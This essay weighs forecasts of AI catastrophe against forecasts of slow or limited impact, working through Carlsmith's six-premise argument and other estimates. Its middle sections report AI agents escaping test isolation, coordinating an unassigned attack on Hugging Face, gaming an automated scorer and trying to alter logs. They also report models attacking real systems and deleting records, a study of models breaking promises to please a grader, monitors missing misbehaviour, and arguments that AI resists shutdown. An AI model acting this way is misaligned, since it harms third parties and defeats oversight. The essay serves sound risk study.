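# Assessing forecasts of AI catastrophe against the case for slow or limited impact

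## Putting the two forecasts in comparable terms

Forecasts of AI catastrophe estimate the probability that artificial intelligence will kill a large share of humanity or permanently end human control. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both raised this worry in the early years of computing. It reached a wide public in 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

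Opinion has since gathered around two views. People who hold the catastrophe forecast see a substantial chance of catastrophe, several per cent or more, within years or decades. People who hold the limited-impact forecast expect AI's effects to be slow or bounded enough to make catastrophe very unlikely, and they cite technical limits, slow adoption, regulation and public resistance.

Forecasts of AI catastrophe and forecasts of slow or limited impact often address different questions. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance and an economist who expects AI to take thirty years to change the economy have not yet contradicted each other. We can tell whether they disagree only if each forecast specifies an event, a date and a condition.

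There is some evidence that putting the two forecasts in comparable terms is worthwhile. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, and in 82% of the pairs the conclusions could not both be true. Yet the two sides rarely disagreed about current facts. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, agree on the present state of the technology and that extinction is unacceptable. They disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. One podcast is a narrow sample, but evidence can in principle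 settle disagreements of this kind.

### What counts as the event

An AI catastrophe here means an outcome in which AI kills a large share of humanity or permanently ends human control. An existential catastrophe, such as extinction, permanently destroys humanity's long-term prospects. A plague that killed a third of the world's people would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, provided the survivors could rebuild. People in the field often quote a personal "p(doom)", and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says the "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation. There is no standard method for estimating p(doom).

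Most catastrophe forecasts depend on misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives a small example. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot without collecting it. The agent had learned an aim that produced the intended behavior during training but not after the coin was moved.

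Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems that act against their wishes. The *International AI Safety Report* reserves the term for severe cases, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". That is a wide range, so Apollo Research, an AI safety laboratory, uses three bands, which *Signals in the Noise* (2026) summarises: deviation, where the harm falls short of national consequences; bounded loss of control, where the damage is severe and containment is difficult but possible; and strict loss of control, which is permanent and maximally severe. Even a permanent loss need not mean extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) allows for outcomes ranging from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity.

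*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses a much wider definition, in which control is the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. AI far below the level of superintelligence can cause people to lose some of that ability, and the potential for such losses has existed for a long time. One person may therefore call loss of control a present danger while another calls it a remote possibility, and both may be right under their own definitions. A probability of "loss of control" is of little use unless its author specifies which band it refers to.

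### Speed, scale and direction

The catastrophe forecast usually rests on a view about how powerful AI will become and how soon. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) calls this view the superintelligence perspective and breaks it into three claims.

1. Imminent recursive self-improvement. Within a few years AI will do most of the research that makes better AI, and progress will then feed on itself and speed up dramatically.
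2. Imminent superintelligence. This loop will quickly produce AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every intellectual task.
3. Imminent transformation. Electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live. Superintelligence will remake the world very shortly after it arrives, perhaps by packing a century of technological progress into a decade.

Current systems already help with AI research, so saying that "AI is improving AI" does not establish the opening claim. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the policy institute RAND, sets the threshold at systems that can automate all or nearly all AI research and development.

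Williams is broadly a sceptic himself. He argues that each claim combines a direction with a speed and a scale, and that the best sceptical arguments address only the speed and scale. They show, at most, that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and transformation more gradual, not that AI is heading somewhere else. In the week he wrote, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Results like that make it hard for sceptics to dispute the direction.

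The three claims of the superintelligence perspective give a direction but no date, so they are compatible with almost any probability for the next twenty years. None of them is about harm either, so someone can accept all three and expect a golden age. To forecast catastrophe, one must also assume that the systems will be misaligned or that people will misuse them, and that nobody will stop the damage in time.

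### What sceptics are sceptical of

Some sceptics think that superintelligence is out of reach, at least for the present approach. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues that nobody knows how to build such machines, that they may not be possible, and that scaling up language models will not produce them. LeCun holds a similar view but gives a rough timeline. Sarma and colleagues quote him as expecting human-level AI to take "several years if not a decade", with a long tail of later possibilities. A decade is short enough that a forecaster could share LeCun's view of the technology and still worry about the 2030s.

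Others expect AI to become powerful but to spread slowly through firms, institutions and daily life. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they predict that the economic and social effects will take decades. They distinguish invention (new AI methods), innovation (products that use them), adoption (one person's or firm's decision to use a product) and diffusion (the social process by which adoption grows). They argue that a leap in methods does not automatically speed up the later stages.

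A third group trusts institutions and countermeasures. LeCun also belongs to this group. In the interview that Koçak and colleagues analysed, he argued that personal AI assistants would screen out manipulative AI much as spam filters screen email, and that breakthroughs would spread too quickly for any one actor to gain a lasting advantage. Other experts expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour before it does serious damage.

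All of these people think catastrophe is unlikely, but for different reasons. Newport's argument lowers the probability that anyone builds superintelligence. The slow-diffusion argument mostly makes the expected dates later. Trust in countermeasures lowers the probability of disaster even if superintelligence arrives on schedule. Evidence that refutes one of these arguments may not affect the others.

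*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) includes a chart that helps to place the two forecasts. Its vertical axis shows how seriously a person takes AI's potential to transform society. Its horizontal axis shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capable system and an actual effect, such as clinical trials, regulation and the habits of organisations. The top left is technological determinism, the view that superintelligence will remove the bottlenecks. The bottom right is for people who treat today's professions and rules as fixed, so that technology must adapt to them. The three researchers put themselves at the top right because they think that AI is transformative and its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but that human and organisational change sets the pace of the transformation. The bottom left is for people who take neither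 AI's potential nor the bottlenecks seriously.

The researchers published the chart with the launch of their own organisation, STABL, and it unsurprisingly makes their corner look the most sensible. It is still useful for two reasons. First, it separates two versions of the limited-impact forecast. Fast progress in the laboratories counts against sceptics at the bottom right but is what those at the top right predicted. Second, it has no axis for harm, so the top left corner holds both chief executives who promise a century of progress in a few years and some of the industry's fiercest critics, who share the executives' view of how powerful AI will be but dread the result.

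### Slow, limited and safe

People on both sides switch between three separate claims as if they were the same. "AI will be slow" is about timing, "AI will be limited" is about how far AI's abilities or effects will ever go, and "AI will be safe" is about whether the outcome is good.

AI could cause a catastrophe even if it spreads slowly. Chin and colleagues summarise a scenario from Jan Kulveit and co-workers in which no AI ever seizes power. Instead, economies, cultures and states come to rely less and less on people, so the incentives to serve people weaken. Eventually humans are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". This could take decades, and every step could look reasonable to whoever took it. If the condition became permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe caused by slow diffusion.

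Fast AI development can end well. Suppose superintelligence arrives within a few years, does what its developers and the public want, and helps cure most diseases within a decade. Many AI executives predict roughly this. Such an outcome would confirm all three of Williams's claims without being a catastrophe.

Limited AI can also do harm. Newport, who calls superintelligence a fairy tale, still expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". His example is from the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

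A forecast of "slow" AI needs to specify what will be slow. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it is deployed in products, and when it begins to have measurable effects on society. A researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct. In one 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116.

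The gap between these stages also raises a crux, a question whose answer would change what a forecaster believes about the larger one. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI. If so, slow diffusion slows the danger too. But if the worst risks can arise inside a developer's company, slow diffusion outside it is much less reassuring.

### What "10% risk" leaves out

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an extinction probability is informative only if it comes with a time horizon, assumptions about deployment, evidence and a definition of the endpoint. Few of the figures in circulation include all four. The following figures come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) and *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), in which the Machine Intelligence Research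 Institute (MIRI) introduces the risk.

| Forecaster | Probability | Event | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10% | AI wipes out humanity | Within 20 years | None |
| Hinton, April 2024 | More than 50% | "The existential threat" | None | None |
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | 20% | "Turns out catastrophic" | None | None |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" | None | None |
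| 38% of surveyed AI researchers, 2023 | At least 10% | "Extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | None | AI can outperform humans at all tasks |
| MIRI researchers | No number; the "expected outcome" | Human extinction | None | Someone builds superintelligence with roughly today's methods |

Hinton's two figures may reflect neither a contradiction nor a change of mind, since only one has a date and only one clearly refers to extinction.

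The annual risk a forecast implies depends heavily on its date. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over twenty years would come to about 0.5% a year. The same 10% over three years would come to about 3.5% a year, which over twenty years would add up to roughly an even chance.

The severity of a predicted catastrophe matters as much as its probability. With about eight billion people alive, a 10% chance that AI kills everyone means 800 million expected deaths, while a 10% chance that it kills a tenth of humanity means 80 million. A 10% chance of permanent disempowerment might mean no deaths at all, so comparing it with the other two requires a value judgement that forecasting can't settle.

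The condition attached to a forecast is the easiest part to miss. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of superintelligence by a certain date at 30%, and the chance of catastrophe if it is built by then at 10%. The unconditional risk is then 0.10 × 0.30, or 3%, plus whatever risk AI poses without superintelligence. A sceptic could accept nearly all of MIRI's conditional claim and still forecast a low risk by this route. If they put the conditional risk of extinction at 95% but the chance of superintelligence by that date at 2%, the result is 1.9%. They would agree with the MIRI researchers about what superintelligence would do, but disagree about whether it is coming.

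Both camps could estimate the probability that, by the end of 2045, AI will have killed at least a tenth of humanity or people will have permanently lost the ability to correct, stop or replace AI systems that act against their wishes. This probability is unconditional, so it must include the chance that nobody builds superintelligence. The cut-offs are arbitrary, and nobody in 2045 could confirm that a loss of control was permanent. But someone who holds the catastrophe forecast would answer several per cent or more, and someone who holds the limited-impact forecast would answer a small fraction of that, so they would be disagreeing about the same outcome.

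### Odds and the likelihood ratio

Once the forecasts are about the same thing, evidence can shift belief from one to the other. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, which compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% equals odds of 1 to 4.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one forecast. It is the probability of the observation if one forecast describes the world correctly, divided by its probability if the other does. The rule for updating is:

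new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader gives the catastrophe forecast a 20% chance of being right and the limited-impact forecast an 80% chance. Within a year, an AI system might carry out a long, open-ended research project without help and have the result accepted by expert reviewers. Suppose this has a 60% chance of happening under the catastrophe forecast and a 20% chance under the limited-impact forecast (all these numbers are invented). If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3, so the odds on the catastrophe forecast rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43%. If it doesn't, the ratio is 40/80, or 1/2, and the probability falls to about 11%.

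An observation helps distinguish two forecasts only to the extent that its probability differs between them. Suppose the observation is another year of rising scores on standard AI tests. Sarma and colleagues point out that people on both sides of the argument about technical limits expect those gains to continue. If the chance of this observation is 95% under either forecast, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. If it is 95% under the forecast that the reader considers 20% likely and 90% under the other, that 20% becomes 21%.

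The 43% in this example is the probability that the catastrophe forecast is the right picture, not the probability of a catastrophe. Most people who hold that forecast do not think disaster is certain. If the risk is 30% under their picture and 0.5% under the other, the successful research project raises the reader's overall estimate of the risk from about 6% to about 13%.

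## Breaking the case for catastrophe into steps that can be tested

Most catastrophe forecasts rest on an argument about loss of control, in which people build AI systems that can plan, the systems turn out to have the wrong aims, and they gain so much power that nobody can stop them. A forecaster who puts a single probability on the whole argument gives critics little to test. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, split the argument into six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) and estimated the probability of each one separately.

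The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power would let them do. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, but "strategic agents" is easier to remember.

Each probability is conditional on all the premises above it, so multiplying the six gives the probability that all six premises are true by 2070. The last three columns of the table each replace two of Carlsmith's numbers with invented ones, shown in bold.

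| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith, 2021 | Faster progress | Easier alignment and recovery | Harder alignment and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility: people can build strategic agents at a bearable cost | 65% | **95%** | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | **95%** | 80% | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty: agents that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than agents that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 40% | **10%** | **80%** |
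| Harm: some agents in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 40% | **10%** | **80%** |
| Catastrophe: that outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All six | 5.1% | 8.9% | 0.3% | 21% |

Carlsmith rounded his result to about 5% and would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. He held these numbers loosely. Low and high guesses for the premises gave him results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

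The recalculation shows that the disagreement has to be about alignment and recovery from failure. News of fast AI progress mainly affects the estimates for possibility and incentives, and even if both were certain, Carlsmith's other numbers would give only 9.9%. A forecaster who puts the risk at 30% must therefore think that alignment is harder, or recovery from failure less likely, than Carlsmith did in 2021. A sceptic who is certain that strategic agents are coming, but puts alignment difficulty and disempowerment at 10% each and keeps Carlsmith's other numbers, gets 0.6%.

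### The objection to multiplying

Some critics think that this method makes almost any risk look small. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so every extra premise lowers the total. Ten steps at 90% each give a total of about 35%. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. If one premise is that AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, someone who estimates the next step with today's world in mind will probably go too low. Finally, the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. For example, a laboratory might build a dangerous agent out of curiosity, even if it had no strong incentive to do so.

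Carlsmith accepts the last point and treats his total as a lower bound. On the others, he replies that a short argument can leave its steps unstated without removing them, and that some outcomes do require many things to happen. He also redid the estimate with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is weak evidence against bias, because by then he was used to thinking in six steps. Still, the objection doesn't establish the right total, though it is a reason to re-examine each conditional estimate, starting with those for alignment and disempowerment, which could rise the most.

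### Building strategic agents

Carlsmith based his 65% estimate for possibility on forecasts of AI progress, and anyone who expects the current approach to stall will give a lower figure. Some critics doubt that anyone can build systems powerful enough to disempower humanity by 2070. The philosopher Thorstad (2026) notes this objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* but does not rely on it. Bensinger and colleagues, who set out MIRI's case, see no reason for progress to stop at the human level. The Go program AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the game to beating every human player in three days. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it is a poor guide to research or politics. But Carlsmith's premise requires much less than superintelligence, since a strategic agent need only beat the best humans at some of the tasks that bring power.

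His main doubt about incentives was that planning might not be very useful. Companies might get most of their work done with collections of specialised systems that don't pursue goals of their own. Bensinger and colleagues argue that solving long problems and pursuing goals are essentially the same thing, because any long project runs into obstacles that the system must keep getting around. Events since 2021 support their view. Developers now build agents that work on a single task for many hours, and single runs lasted more than a day in some of the cybersecurity tests Anthropic has described, so a figure of 80% for incentives looks low today.

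### Whether alignment is hard

Carlsmith distinguishes between a system that would not seek power in unintended ways in any possible situation and one that doesn't do so in the situations it actually encounters. He expected the first kind to be very difficult to build. He calls the second property practical alignment, and he was much less sure that it would be hard to achieve, because developers can test a system, limit its abilities and monitor its use, and companies have reasons not to release a product they distrust. His 40% reflects that uncertainty.

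The pessimistic case starts from how developers train these systems. They reward outputs they like, and training finds whatever internal machinery produces those outputs, without anyone writing in the aims directly. Bensinger and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but left them pursuing stand-ins for that goal, such as sweet and fatty food.

Thorstad objects that misalignment has to be severe to cause a catastrophe. An AI system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would worry about it. The argument requires systems that care so little about human disempowerment, or so much about something else, that they would accept disempowering humans to achieve their goals. Thorstad thinks the standard examples of misaligned systems fall far short of that, and many involve very simple programs.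 He also tried a well-known thought experiment on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. He told it to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

Bensinger and colleagues would not be reassured by this, since a system can pass an ethics test without having the values it tests for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, supports their caution. It examines whether a model behaves well because its developers want it to, or because it expects its grader, the automatic process that scores its work, to reward good behaviour. The two motives usually lead to the same actions, so the researchers had to find a way to separate them.

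Researchers made two copies of a snapshot of OpenAI's o3 model from partway through training, then trained each copy on a different set of made-up documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and in the other these preferences were reversed. Both copies then did coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

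Of the two copies made from a snapshot late in training, the one that had learned that the grader rewards finishing broke its promise 87% of the time, and the other 9%. For copies of an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the model's honesty had come to depend much more on what it had learned about the grader's rewards.

This is good evidence that training can produce an unintended aim. It also weakens Thorstad's test, because a model that gives the answer a grader would like will refuse to spread tumours whatever its aims are. But the snapshots came from a training run without safety training, so they were not the model OpenAI's customers used. The trend was also stronger on some tasks than others, and breaking a promise about a piece of code is much less serious than accepting the end of human control.

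### Whether misaligned AI would seek power

Most versions of the argument get from misalignment to a trillion dollars of damage through instrumental convergence, the idea that money, influence and survival help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will pursue them. Bensinger and colleagues add that a capable agent will tend to resist being switched off or having its goals changed, because either would stop it from achieving its current goals.

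Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals, but he denies that an agent will therefore pursue it by any means. Money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and about other people. The argument for catastrophe depends on many kinds of agents wanting power enough to disempower humanity to get it. Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to support a similar claim mathematically, using a model in which most possible reward functions favour keeping options open. Thorstad argues that their theorem does not establish that agents would go as far as disempowering humanity.

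*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes that critics such as Thorstad and the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow find a lack of support for the claim that AI systems will seek power, which is different from showing that they won't. Carlsmith's premise is also weaker than the claim Thorstad attacks, because it requires only that some of the agents in use seek power on a large scale. If companies run millions of agents, a rare tendency to seek power could be enough to satisfy the premise. But a rare tendency would be less likely to lead to humanity's disempowerment, because most agents would still be working for people.

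Carlsmith's threshold of $1 trillion is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He gave a 35% chance that misaligned agents would never do that much damage. He expected smaller failures to come first and serve as warnings, and he thought companies and governments would have strong reasons to prevent larger ones.

### The incidents of 2026

Several failures in 2026 might count as warnings of this kind. The largest was in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI let outsiders investigate, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the results. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory.

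OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, seemingly mainly to learn how their tasks were scored. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for another way to get a passing score. Over 90% of the agents active on their message board during the attack joined in quickly, although their reasoning showed that they recognised it as unethical and outside their task. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Others looked for ways to alter the records of their actions. In the cases the investigators saw, they were always trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people.

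The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Their remit did not cover a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed three cases on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It later found a fourth. In all four, the test's designers had told the company's Claude models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. Another attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target and deleted some of that company's records.

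One way to read these events is as containment mistakes that the companies found and fixed. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. The models kept to a narrow goal, and the company found no attempt to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents. It has since tightened its monitoring and its rules for outside testers. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The outside damage in all these cases was also a tiny fraction of a trillion dollars.

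The incidents can also be read as early signs of loss of control. Cotra and her colleagues' findings fit this reading better than Anthropic's do, because hundreds of agents cooperated on a project that nobody had assigned. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. Researchers told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

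Anthropic's view has moved in this direction. In July it described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they had reached was simulated. After a fuller investigation it blamed two forms of misalignment: the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they pursued the task recklessly. When the researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the outside systems were real, Mythos 5 still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's tests before release had not detected misalignment this severe. One of its new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it concluded from the model's reasoning that nothing was real.

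*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes another case, in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Because the access was deliberate, these actions are hard to explain as a containment mistake.

The two readings are compatible, since poor containment let the agents reach other people's computers and misalignment explains what they did there. The incidents make the alignment difficulty in Carlsmith's argument more likely, because two leading developers had trained models that broke rules they could recognise. They are weaker evidence about disempowerment, because the developers could still end the runs, and activity on the OpenAI agents' message board fell sharply after many of those runs finished.

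In its Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In February it had rated the risk very low. Anthropic has an interest in reporting low risk, and METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had not adequately supported a separate claim, that its models posed very low catastrophic risk by automating research. Even if the rating of "low" is correct, it applies to current models, so someone can accept it and still expect a catastrophe from their successors.

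### From damage to disempowerment

Carlsmith put the probability that a trillion dollars of damage would lead to permanent disempowerment no higher than 40%, because people respond to disasters by recalling products, passing laws and signing agreements. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors, and scientists have largely avoided human cloning for ethical reasons. Even if some misaligned agents did great harm, people might contain them and make the next ones safer.

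He also describes how this could fail. AI might improve too quickly for people to learn from one failure before the next, especially if AI is doing much of the research. Careful developers might lose ground to careless ones. A misaligned agent might behave well for years after its release, until it had a good chance of success. It could then use copies of itself, stolen or earned money, hired or deceived people, and weapons. None of these would guarantee success, because the world's infrastructure suits humans and people would be trying to stop the agent.

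Some object on philosophical grounds to the last premise, that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe. They argue that AI systems that replaced us might be wiser than we are, or might create a good future of their own. Carlsmith replies that people may eventually decide to share power with AI, but that they should choose this rather than have it forced on them. The premise is true by definition in a forecast that counts any permanent end of human control as a catastrophe. Leaving it out raises his overall estimate only from 5.1% to 5.4%.

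### More confident arguments

MIRI's researchers use much the same steps but reach a far higher probability. Bensinger and colleagues write that, if they had to give a figure, MIRI's research leadership would put the chance of extinction without an aggressive government response at "upward of 90%". For the probabilities of six premises to multiply to 90%, they would have to average more than 98%. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, do think the key steps are close to certain. They expect superintelligence to pursue its goals relentlessly, and they think today's methods give developers almost no way to choose those goals.

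Their confidence depends heavily on how much practice people will get at fixing failures. Engineers normally make new technology safe by letting it fail and fixing it. Bensinger and colleagues argue that this won't work for superintelligence, because many of the relevant problems don't appear in weaker systems and the first serious failure could kill everyone. The incidents of 2026 count somewhat against this, since recklessness and unauthorised cooperation both appeared in systems that people could still switch off. But finding a problem early helps only if the fix also works in stronger systems, and Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may only teach a model what graders reward in that setting. Confidence above 90% is hard to justify if AI takes years to pass through the human level, because people will have failures to learn from during that time, but MIRI's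 argument is much stronger if it takes weeks.

Paul Christiano is less certain of disaster than MIRI but expects the danger very soon. He helped invent training AI on human feedback, once led alignment work at OpenAI, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems with their own goals would make the important decisions on Earth, and that people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die.

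A week later, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk of takeover over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers go at full speed without precautions. He gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year unless developers slow down. Carlsmith's original 5%, spread evenly over the years to 2070, comes to about 0.1% a year, so Christiano's estimate of takeover risk for the coming year is about a hundred times as high.

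Most of that difference is about timing. If a takeover requires superintelligence, Christiano's full-speed numbers imply a risk of more than 30% once it exists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers proceed as fast as they can. Carlsmith's 2021 numbers give about a 10% chance of disempowerment once people can build strategic agents and have strong incentives to do so, and MIRI's figure is above 90%. The conditions differ, since superintelligence is a higher bar than a strategic agent, but the estimates still vary very widely among people who all take the argument seriously.

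According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Christiano supported such an early date by citing the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. But computers can check answers in mathematics, and success there may not carry over to tasks that need judgement. Christiano also worries that laboratories could not slow down safely even if they wanted to, because their security is too weak to stop a rival from stealing their methods. He therefore wants them to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which he thinks could take six to twelve months. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people share this view.

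### Other routes to catastrophe

All of these estimates concern loss of control. To cause a catastrophe that way, AI would have to overcome technical limits, and then developers' and governments' attempts to correct it. Slow adoption would give less protection than it might seem to, because the break-ins of 2026 happened while the agents were being tested, not while customers were using them. Public resistance could matter if it stopped companies from building such systems at all.

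*The AI Risk Spectrum* also covers deliberate misuse and what it calls systemic risks, which include concentration of power and the gradual loss of human influence. These routes to catastrophe don't require a misaligned AI, so even perfect alignment would not eliminate them.

The greatest fear about deliberate misuse is that AI will help someone make a biological weapon. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested part of that fear in a real laboratory. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model the work of producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best AI models of mid-2025, with the safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%),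 a difference that could easily be due to chance.

With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a moderate effect. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that access to a chatbot in 2025 did not turn novices into virologists. It is weaker evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026, and it doesn't cover trained biologists, who already have the practical skills the novices lacked.

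Technical limits, the need for materials and hands-on skill, and developers' safeguards all make misuse harder, but the safeguards have gaps. Anthropic reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that between December 2025 and August 2026 it disrupted operations that included cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. Yet The Next Web found in the company's own Risk Report that its bioweapon filters had not been running on contractors' chats for eleven months. Slow adoption of AI does little to prevent misuse, since a single capable group could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

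To concentrate power, a small group would have to use obedient AI in place of the officials, soldiers and workers whose cooperation rulers have always depended on. In the worst case, the result is a totalitarian government that nobody can remove. The group would first have to spread AI through armies and bureaucracies, so slow adoption is a serious obstacle. Courts, elections and public resistance are serious obstacles too. These protections would be weakest where a government is already authoritarian, or where it acts before the public notices.

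Kulveit and co-workers describe a gradual loss of human influence, which slow adoption might only delay. Technical limits would prevent it only if AI never became good enough to take over most human work and decisions. Laws and public resistance could keep people in charge, but voters and legislators would have to insist on this while competitors gained from handing over more to AI. Carlsmith's hope that disasters will prompt a correction is also weaker here, because there may never be a single disaster to react to.

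## How much weight forecasters' records and historical base rates deserve

People who accept roughly the same six premises put the risk anywhere from under 1% to over 90%, so a check that doesn't depend on the details of the argument would help. Forecasters call such a check the outside view. They count how often something similar has happened before (the base rate) or look at whose predictions have tended to come true.

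### Base rates for doom and for speed

Predictions of doom have a poor record. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but far fewer did. In 1999 many people feared that computers everywhere would fail at the turn of the year, but very few computers did. Prophets have wrongly predicted the end of the world for millennia.

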